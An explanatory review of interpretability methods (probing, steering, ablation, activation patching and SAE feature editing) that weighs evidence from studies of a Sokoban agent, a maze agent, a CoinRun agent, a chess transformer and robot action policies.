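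Features were more useful as clues to what a classifier had picked up. One feature, mainly active on punctuation, separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT samples turned out to end with a full stop more often. Kantamneni and colleagues could also have found this by running an ordinary probe on other text and looking at what activated it most strongly. Another feature recognised Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description wrongly said it was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

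These results are a good reason to use an ordinary probe when only prediction matters, but they are weaker evidence about how a network computes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the variables a network uses might help a probe only slightly. The winning probes may also have relied on information that the network does not use.

### Predicting a Sokoban agent's moves

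Researchers can use Sokoban to test both prediction and use in a reinforcement learning agent. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with levels of 10 by 10 squares and four boxes. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

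The agent is called DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through all three layers three times before each move. With about 1.29 million parameters, it is small by current standards, but it solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a more difficult set. It also solves more levels if it can process the first screen several times before moving, which suggests that it is working out a plan.

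Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes for four labels:

- **Box direction:** which way a box will move from a given square, if one is going to
- **Agent direction:** which way the agent will move when it next visits a given square, if it is going to
- **Next box:** which box the agent will move next
- **Next target:** which target will receive the next box

The direction probes read 192 numbers at each square from the memory of all three layers. The box-direction probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Its predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time at the start. This fits the idea that the agent improves its plan during that time, although predictions from an activation that merely followed the plan would improve too.

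Another probe predicted the critic's output with an r² between 0.977 and 0.997, a score that could easily be misread as evidence that the layer stores a value estimate. The researchers suspect that the probe was instead detecting how many squares the agent was going to step on. Every step carries the same penalty, so the length of the plan nearly determines the value.

### Steering with a probe

To find out whether the agent uses what a probe reads, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activation until the probe gave a different answer, and then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. If h is the activation and p is the probe's list of weights, the edited activation is

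h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

The number α sets the probe's minimum response after the edit. If the response h · p is already at least α, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula makes the smallest change that raises the response to α.

For example, take h = (1, 2), p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The probe's response is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 19 too low. The squared length of p is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds 19/25 = 0.76 times p:

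h′ = (1, 2) + 0.76 × (3, 4) = (3.28, 5.04)

The new response is 3 × 3.28 + 4 × 5.04 = 30, as intended. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the responses for the other possible answers to zero. They tried several values of α for each probe and kept the one that worked best, because a weak edit may do nothing and a very strong one can make the agent act randomly.

In the results below, the causal effect is the percentage of edits after which the agent acted as the edited probe predicted.

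| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

F1 is a poor guide to causal effect here. The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe but has slightly less effect. The F1 scores for box direction and next box differ by only 12 points, but the average effect is nine times as large for box direction.

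The "best case" needs some care. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often resisted edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. They therefore tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if at least one worked without causing such a dead end. This is a reasonable way to allow for bad instructions, but three attempts also give three chances to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance q of working, at least one would work with probability

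1 − (1 − q)³

Putting the average effects into this formula gives 87.0, 19.8, 15.6 and 13.2, which are all close to the figures in the best-case column. More attempts alone could therefore produce the higher figures, so they don't show that dead ends were the main reason for the failures.

Random behaviour could also produce successes. An agent that chose uniformly among four directions would match a given instruction 25% of the time, and at least one of three instructions 58% of the time. The box-direction probe clearly beats both rates, so the edits were probably doing more than confusing the agent. Equally large edits in random directions would be a better comparison, because they would show how the real agent behaves when disturbed.

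### When a good probe has little effect

A low causal effect may mean that the agent doesn't use the concept, and this may be true of "next target". An agent that has planned a route for every box could push the boxes along those routes without looking up which target comes next, although an observer could work out the next target from the routes.

But even when the agent uses a concept, the probe may read it from a neuron that doesn't affect the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent moves right whenever its first neuron is above 1, and its second neuron is always three times the first but has no effect on its moves. A probe can read the first neuron with weights (1, 0) or the second with weights (0, 1/3) and make the same predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 for the first choice and 1/3 for the second.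 Training with this penalty would therefore select the second neuron, even though only the first affects the agent's moves.

Using the steering formula to raise the probe's response from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the activation (0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 4.5). The probe then predicts a move to the right, but the agent doesn't make one because its first neuron hasn't changed. Rescaling the neurons before training would remove this particular preference, but the two sets of weights would still predict equally well, and no one could tell from the recordings which neuron the agent uses.

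An edit can also be incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activation only at the square where the box, target or agent currently was. Activations across the rest of the board still encoded the old plan, which may have overridden the edit. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

There is some evidence that the agent sometimes uses the agent-direction concept. In a level built with two equally good routes, an edit with the agent-direction probe on the first step was enough to make the agent take whichever route the researchers chose. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that agent-direction information matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. If so, including both situations in the tests would have lowered the average.

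The later paper also attributes the problem to the probes, concluding that they put weight on channels that are only spuriously correlated with the plan as well as on those that carry it. Editing the agent-movement channels directly had a best-case effect of 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The paper describes what probes find as predictive rather than causal, but this seems too strong for box direction, where direct edits scored 86.3% and the probe 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. A probe can therefore find a direction that works well for steering, but if steering fails, the researcher still has to check whether another direction for the same concept would have worked.

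## What does changing a labelled feature show?

Taufeeque and colleagues had to edit the Sokoban agent's activations and observe its behaviour to find out whether it used the information their probes read. Methods for making such edits differ in what replaces the original value, and therefore in what a change in behaviour can show.

### Removing a feature or replacing it

Suppose a channel has the value 2 when a ghost is on the left, which happens in 20% of frames, and 0 otherwise. Zero ablation sets the channel to 0 on every frame. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many frames, here 0.4. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another frame picked at random.

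Zero ablation gives later layers nothing unusual here, because this channel is normally 0 when there is no ghost. If the channel were instead 5 without a ghost and 8 with one, a 0 would be unlike anything in training, and the agent might play badly for that reason alone. Mean ablation avoids extreme values, but it inserts 0.4, which never occurs in normal play. Resampling always inserts a value that does occur, but that value may contradict the rest of the activation. The drawn value also matches the original 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, so resampling often changes nothing.

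All three methods test necessity. If the agent plays worse, it needed something in the channel, but the drop doesn't show what, because the same channel might also carry other information, such as the position of a wall. If the agent plays as well as before, another channel may hold a copy of the information. Backup components can also make an important part of the network look unnecessary. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes these components in language models, where they normally do little but become active after an ablation.

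In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two frames and copies the channel's value from one run into the other. Copying the 2 from a frame with a ghost into a frame without one tests sufficiency. If the agent now dodges to the right, the channel's value was enough to cause the move, given everything else in that frame. Copying the 0 the other way tests necessity again, this time with a value taken from a specific frame. Because the researcher chooses both frames, patching can also test whether the behaviour changes in the way the label implies, not just whether it changes.

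### Interchange interventions

Researchers call patching an interchange intervention when they use it to test a hypothesis about what a part of the network represents. The theory behind it is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes a small model of how the network might work, then checks whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in that model.

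In an invented example, an agent is in a corridor with a target at one end, and a ghost sometimes guards the target. The small model has two variables, T for the side the target is on and G for whether a ghost is guarding it. The agent moves away from the target if a ghost is guarding it and towards it otherwise. The researcher believes that a certain channel stores T.

In the first run, the target is on the left with no ghost, and the agent moves left. In the second, the target is on the right with a ghost, and the agent again moves left. The researcher repeats the first run with the channel's value from the second. In the small model, this changes T to "right" and leaves G at "no ghost", so the agent should move right, even though it moved left in both original runs. If the channel stored "about to move left" instead, copying its value would change nothing, because the agent was about to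 move left in both runs.

In general, let N be the network's action and M the small model's. For a frame b and another frame s, the hypothesis requires

N(b, with the channel's value from s) = M(b, with T from s)

For T, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network if this holds for every pair of frames. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report how often the two sides agree. A well-chosen pair of frames can separate "target on the left" from "about to move left", even if the two are true together in almost every ordinary frame and no label score could tell them apart. The test depends on the rest of the small model, so a channel that stores T can fail if the researcher has the rule about ghosts wrong.

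### An agent that looks for cheese

A maze-solving agent trained by Langosco and colleagues is a partial example. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and picked out 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position.

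If these channels carry only the cheese's location, copying their values from another maze should make the agent act as if the cheese were where it is in that maze. Its behaviour should not change if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Mini and colleagues checked this at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

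We shouldn't expect 100% in the first case, because the new location often requires the same move and the agent sometimes ignores cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also affect the agent through something other than the cheese, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge. But their figure counts any change of action, not only changes to the move that the copied location implies, so their test is weaker than the one in the corridor.

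Any large disturbance might change an agent's behaviour, so they also copied 11 other channels chosen at random. The figures below are the average changes in action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in same place | Cheese in random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese adds 0.38 percentage points to the effect of the cheese channels and nothing to the effect of the others, which supports the label. But about 70% of the cheese channels' effect is present even when the cheese hasn't moved. Averaging over all squares probably understates how well the label fits, because on many squares the cheese doesn't affect the best move. Mini and colleagues still call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

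They could also redirect the agent by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting a single entry of channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step along the direct route to a target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step averages, so the probability of following the whole route is much lower. For a square ten steps away, a value of 0.647 means that the agent takes the direct route without a wasted move only 0.647¹⁰ = 1.3% of the time.

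Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Information about the cheese must therefore also affect the agent's behaviour through parts of the network that Mini and colleagues hadn't found. Comparing an edit with the real change it is supposed to imitate shows how far the edit falls short.

Another experiment used the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The agent therefore uses information in this difference, but adding the difference did not change how often the agent went for the cheese.

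### Making a CoinRun agent blind

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested labels by permanently removing features from a CoinRun agent. They looked for directions in one layer's activations that contributed strongly to the critic's value estimate, and labelled each by looking at where on the screen it was most active. Two of the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

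To remove a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. P deletes the part of an activation that lies along v, so later layers never receive it. The directions they found nearly coincided with single channels, which makes the edit almost the same as zero ablation of one channel. Zero is also a reasonable value here, because it is what a buzzsaw detector should output when there is no buzzsaw.

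They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. The last row shows results for the original agent on levels where the buzzsaws were present but invisible.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
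| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature makes failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common but hardly changes failures at enemies. Removing the left-enemy feature makes failures at enemies more common but hardly changes failures at buzzsaws. General damage to the network would have raised all the failure rates, so these results support the specific prediction based on each label, not only the claim that the agent needs the feature. They also settle a doubt about how the researchers chose the features, since a direction that matters to the critic might not matter to the actor. Removing these features changed how the agent played, so they do matter to the actor.

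Hilton and colleagues say the edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. But after the left-enemy edit, failures involving right-moving enemies rose from about 12 levels to 97, which is an exception if handling those enemies counts as a separate ability. The researchers point out that enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise.

Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The failure rate rose 39% of the way from the original agent's rate to the rate with invisible buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to no more than about 50% without harming other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. "Buzzsaw obstacle" is a good description of what the feature does, but the feature is only part of how the agent avoids buzzsaws.

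### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed test of labels in an agent comes from the later Sokoban paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied the same DRC(3,3) agent. It has 96 memory channels, 32 in each of its three layers. The researchers looked at every channel while the agent played and labelled all but 21.

| Group | What the label says | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box on this square will move in a given direction | 20 |
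| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in a given direction | 10 |
| Combined path | As above, for several directions at once | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent's next move, marked on its own square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, marked on every square | 4 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

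The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". Some represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square at different times in different directions.

These names score only moderately well on an ordinary label metric. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel from 5 facts about the present board and 12 about future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones. For channels without a label it was 0.40, not much lower. They treat these figures as lower bounds, because a linear fit to yes-or-no facts can't capture a plan that is still developing or one that the agent later rejects. They also report that correlations were below 0.20 for every channel when they used only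 the present facts. That is hard to reconcile with the target channels, since the positions of empty targets are among those facts.

The evidence that the agent uses the channels is much stronger. The researchers ablated a channel by setting its stored value to zero and then letting the network recompute it from the previous observation. This deletes the information the channel had stored over many steps but keeps its values close to those seen in training. On medium-difficulty levels, ablating all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Removing more channels should do more damage, so the researchers also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Path channels are therefore about four times as important as the same number of other channels, at least for carrying information across steps.

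The non-path group includes the eight next-action channels. The agent recomputes its next action at every step, so wiping the memory of those channels does little harm, and the 10.5% drop doesn't mean the agent could play without them. The ablation also can't test whether the directions in the labels are correct. If the researchers had swapped the names "box down" and "box left", they would have removed the same 59 channels and measured the same drop.

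To test the directions, the researchers edited channels in ways the labels suggest would change the agent's move. They did this on 10,000 steps of play and counted a success if they could make the agent take any of the alternative actions.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
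| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The scores of about 99% are the least surprising. The network's final layers compute the next move from the pooled channels, so editing those channels nearly sets the action directly. Editing a feature with a box-movement label is more informative, because the label concerns a plan that may span many steps.

As with the probes, accepting any alternative action makes success easier. At least one of three random attempts would succeed about 58% of the time, so the 53.2% success rate for agent movement is weak evidence for that label.

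The researchers say the score is low because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which is plausible. If edits never worked during a push and worked 86.3% of the time otherwise, the observed score would mean the agent was pushing a box in 38% of the sampled steps. Scoring the two kinds of step separately would test this explanation.

An earlier study by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find a plan in the same type of agent. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the study changed the agent's route on simple, purpose-built levels by adding a probe's direction to the activation at a key step. They say they needed their own adjustable edit to see an effect on hard ordinary levels. Success on a level with two neat routes may therefore be weak evidence of how much control the same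 edit gives elsewhere.

### What the weights add

The agent's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on any set of recorded frames. At each step, the network updates a channel using small grids of weights called kernels, which combine the values on a square and its neighbours. Along a single row, the contribution of a "box right" channel R to its own next value on square j has the form

w₁R(j − 1) + w₂R(j) + w₃R(j + 1)

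If the label is correct, R(j − 1) is high when a box on square j − 1 will move right. That push would bring the box to square j, where another push could continue the path, so a positive w₁ extends the plan forwards from the box. A positive w₃ extends it backwards from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate kernels of both kinds, and the pattern points in the labelled direction for all four labels.

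Other kernels fit the labels too. Some connect "box down" to "box right", which lets a path turn a corner. These have smaller weights, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the kernels spread back along the path, erasing it. One "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel but shifts it up by one square, which is where the agent must stand to push a box down. Connections like these would be unnecessary if the channels merely accompanied the plan. However, the clearest pictures are averages over many kernels, and individual kernels often have the pattern shifted by a square or with extra squares added.

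Reading the weights also led to predictions that the researchers could test:

- Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, which should leave one plan per box. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active.
- Negative values at obstacles should erase a blocked path. When the researchers made such values positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones, which also use negative values for other purposes.
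- The agent should choose the route that connects first, even if it isn't the shortest. The researchers started the agent's memory with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, and the agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, the agent took the shorter.

The last result is especially good evidence because the agent usually appears to prefer short routes, so a researcher who only watched it play would probably have predicted the wrong choice. But the result comes from a single hand-built level.

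The weights show why the agent's channels are also redundant. A kernel can move information only one square at a time, so copies of a channel in several layers let a plan grow by several squares per step. Ablating one copy may slow this growth without stopping it, which would make that copy look unimportant.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more agents and automatically labelled their channels by how well each one predicted future moves. All four had similar path channels and kernels, and most had the same suppression between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones on the original agent (F1 of 73.7%). The extra agents show that training reliably produces this structure, but the researchers repeated only the labelling and the weight analysis on them, not the ablations.

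### A missed checkmate

Transformer channels don't line up as neatly with squares and directions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning and plays at grandmaster level without search. They divided each layer into 16,384 features using methods similar to SAEs, except that these methods learn to reproduce what the layer computes instead of rebuilding its activation.

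In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. They removed a feature labelled "own pawn" at g2, where White has a pawn that seems unrelated to the checkmate. For comparison, they also removed the pawn itself from the board.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
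| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The two changes have almost the same effect on all three moves. This is close to an ideal test, because changing the real pawn shows what effect changing the feature should have if the label is right. However, the label is an easy one because the feature is in the first layer and represents something already in the input, so the match is only weak evidence about features for tactics in later layers.

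Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network overrate White's defensive needs. One step in their explanation is a "queen exchange" feature, whose activity falls by 37% when they remove the pawn feature. But when they pushed the queen exchange feature down directly, by twice its original activity, the probability of checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points when they removed the pawn feature. Most of the effect must therefore come through some other path, and the proposed explanation accounts for a small part of it at best.

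In another experiment, Lin and colleagues tested a feature labelled as marking squares that an enemy rook defends along a row. They copied its activity from g7, which the rook defends, to h7, which it doesn't. If h7 were defended, taking the pawn there would no longer be checkmate. The probability of that move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, which is the direction the label implies. Copying an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7 would show how much of the fall comes from disturbing an important square.

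Lin and colleagues also found three features, in different layers, for the squares that White's bishop controls. Blocking the information that all three carry from the bishop to h7 lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting all three at twice their strength lowered it to 0.7%. They take these results as a sign that several layers hold the same information, so ablating any single feature has a weak effect. Redundancy is likely, but the second edit isn't good evidence for it. Subtracting a feature once removes it, so subtracting it twice leaves its opposite, which may be a signal the network never normally produces. The three features also point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.82 to 0.97, so the edits add up to one large change.

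### The patching illusion

Even a patch that changes behaviour exactly as the label predicts can be misleading if it acts on a direction and not a whole channel or layer. To patch a direction v of length 1 from run A into run B, the researcher measures each activation's component along v, p_A and p_B, and computes

x_patched = x_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Makelov and colleagues show how this can succeed even though the network doesn't use v. Consider an agent with a layer of two neurons. The first is 1 when the target is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal play, when the agent finds the target using information that bypasses this layer. However, the agent would move right if the second neuron rose above 0.5.

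Let the target be on the right in run A and on the left in run B, so that the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The components are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the result is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now 1, and the agent moves right, as if the target had moved. The patch used the first neuron's information about the target's side to change the second neuron, which affects the move. The two neurons have no connection in the agent's normal computation, but a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that v stores the target's side. Patching either neuron alone doesn't change the move. Patching the whole layer gives (1, 0), and the agent still moves left.

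Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in language models when they searched for the direction whose patch had the largest intended effect. One was in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method altogether, because a direction they found elsewhere in the same model passed further tests of how the network used it.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics allows another description. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the target's side and have opposite effects on the second neuron, so one could say that the agent uses both and that their effects always cancel. They find this implausible because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in almost every layer of a certain type between two parts of the network that communicate. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that this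 notion of an illusion is too broad, since it would also rule out some explanations that seem good. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

For someone testing an agent's features, the disagreement matters less than the extra checks, which are easy to run. The researcher can patch the whole layer as well as the direction, and check whether later weights use the part of the direction that varies in normal play. The Sokoban labels are less exposed to this problem because they belong to whole channels whose outgoing kernels the researchers examined. An SAE is unlikely to learn v in the example above, because its training doesn't select directions for their effect on behaviour and a component that never varies doesn't help reconstruct activations. But holding an SAE feature at a very high value can still push the activation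 into a region where a normally silent pathway dominates.

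## Do labelled features control what robot policies do?

An edit to a feature in a robot policy has to work over hundreds of steps, and each movement changes the next camera image. Most vision-language-action (VLA) policies learn by imitation, and the studies below report no reinforcement learning in their policies. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how training on reward changes features, but they are still relevant to agents in general.

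Most of the evidence comes from two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA represents each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate action expert, a smaller stack of layers that turns information from the backbone into a short sequence of continuous movements. The simulated tests mostly use LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each.

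### Can a policy run on its SAE's reconstruction?

Before testing single features, researchers can check whether the SAE preserves the information the policy needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) replaced one layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction at every step and counted how often the robot still finished its task.

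| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Success on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

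At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explains 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot never finishes a task. This can happen because explained variance weights each direction by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the robot's actions. Suppose one direction had a variance of 999 and no effect on movement, while another had a variance of 1 and controlled when the gripper closes. An SAE that reconstructed only the first direction would also explain 99.9% of the variance.

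Small errors also compound. Jin and colleagues suggest that a slight reconstruction error can shift an OpenVLA action token to a different value, and the wrong movement then changes the next image. Failed runs typically ended with the robot almost motionless, and it stayed that way because it kept seeing the same image. π0.5's continuous movements seem to tolerate small errors better.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran a similar test on five VLA policies and found that success could depend on how the SAE treated tokens. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of rollouts with an SAE that processed each action token separately, but in only 3% with one that used their average, even though the averaged SAE explained over 95% of the variance. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous movements, fell from 80% to 7%, so discrete tokens can't be the only cause of such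 collapses. SmolVLA did equally well with both kinds of SAE, and X-VLA did better with the averaged one.

### Choosing features by what the robot does

Jin and colleagues then looked for features that change at important moments in a task. They defined these moments from the path of the robot's hand, without using the SAE. An algorithm finds the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. Each point is a keyframe, and a typical rollout has four to seven.

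The next step groups similar keyframes from different rollouts of a task into events, using the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper's state and the progress through the rollout. Grouping by position alone could put picking up an object in the same event as putting it down nearby. Jin and colleagues kept only events that occurred in at least half of a task's rollouts. The method can miss anything that leaves the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

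For OpenVLA, a vision-language model also described each event briefly. These labels describe events, not features, and didn't affect which features the researchers chose. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the individual features remains unclear.

They compared four ways of ranking features:

- **Event-aligned:** how closely the feature's activity around a keyframe follows a brief pulse, a step up or a step down
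- **Window-mean:** the feature's average activity around keyframes
- **Task-mean:** its average activity over all steps
- **Random:** a random choice among features that were active in at least one rollout, leaving out the top features of the other rankings

For example, suppose one feature stays at 10 and another jumps from 0 to 1 at the keyframe. Over the 11 steps around the keyframe, their averages are 10 and 0.55, so window-mean ranks the constant feature higher. The event-aligned score is 0 for the constant feature and about 1.65 for the one that jumps. A jump from 0 to 10 would score ten times as much, so the event-aligned ranking depends on the size of a change as well as its timing.

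To edit feature i, they changed the activation x to

x′ = x + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ

An α of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. The edit adds only the change in the reconstruction to x, so the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. OpenVLA needs that part because it can't run properly on the reconstruction alone.

### What happened when they removed features

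The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, when Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time. They tested the top five features from each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5.

| Location | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
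| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, how much a feature's activity changed at events was a much better guide to its importance than its average activity. The drops of about 4 points for the other two rankings could be noise. Each drop comes from comparing 1,000 edited rollouts with 400 unedited ones, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points even if all rollouts are independent.

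In the action expert, all three rankings included features whose removal made the robot fail almost every time, so the test can't show which ranking is better. Removing random features did far less damage, but those features may have been much less active. Removing a feature changes the activation in proportion to the feature's strength, so removing one that was active in only one rollout would usually change nothing. The random features did the most damage at layer 5, where only about 150 features were ever active and roughly 64 were active at a time, so a typical one was active more than 40% of the time.

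Another experiment controlled for the size of the edit. At layer 17 of the action expert, reducing a selected feature to 60% of its strength lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Moving the activation equally far along a direction in which activations vary strongly lowered success to 79.5%, and moving it equally far in a random direction lowered it to 89.0%. The random edit thus caused almost half as large a drop as the feature edit, though Jin and colleagues picked the random direction from 64 candidates with the event-aligned ranking, which may have made it more harmful than usual. In OpenVLA, the same partial reduction had no measurable effect. They don't report a size-matched comparison for complete removal, so it is unclear how much of OpenVLA's 19.2-point drop depends on the particular features.

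π0.5 does depend on its backbone, despite the small effects there. Removing 16 random active features at once from the backbone's first layer cut the success rate on one suite from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit at layer 16 had almost no effect, probably because fewer layers of the action expert receive information from that late in the backbone.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a feature matters only for the event used to select it. They suppressed the top feature for each of 30 events, both in the task containing that event and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. They suggest that the features contribute to movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and grasping. If so, a label like "releasing the can into the basket" would be far too narrow, even if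 the feature always changed at that moment.

### What task success leaves out

Editing a feature can change how the robot moves without making it fail, so a count of successes can miss the effect. In rollouts where OpenVLA succeeded both with and without the edit, removing an event-aligned feature shifted the hand's path by an average of 4.47 cm, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature.

Amplifying features in π0.5 sometimes made the robot lift a bowl higher. Amplifying one feature to 1.5 times its normal strength raised the maximum lift by 7.2 cm, and amplifying another raised it by 6.1 cm. The robot succeeded in every trial with either one amplified. The second feature came from the random control group, so the event-based ranking did not select a feature that affects lifting. Jin and colleagues picked these two examples from 12 features, so the effects would probably be smaller in a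 new test.

A follow-up used different features and 30 new starting positions per task. Amplifying feature 21 by the same factor raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm more than usual, and doubling the feature's strength raised the bowl by 0.6 cm. When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature didn't increase lift. A second feature raised a milk carton no more than a random feature did. Feature 21 isn't a reliable control for lifting, although "lifts higher" may be a fair description of its effect on this task.

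Removing a feature can also lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to its label. In one π0.5 example, the arm became unstable and stayed that way until time ran out. An unstable arm will fail at almost any task, whatever the removed feature represented.

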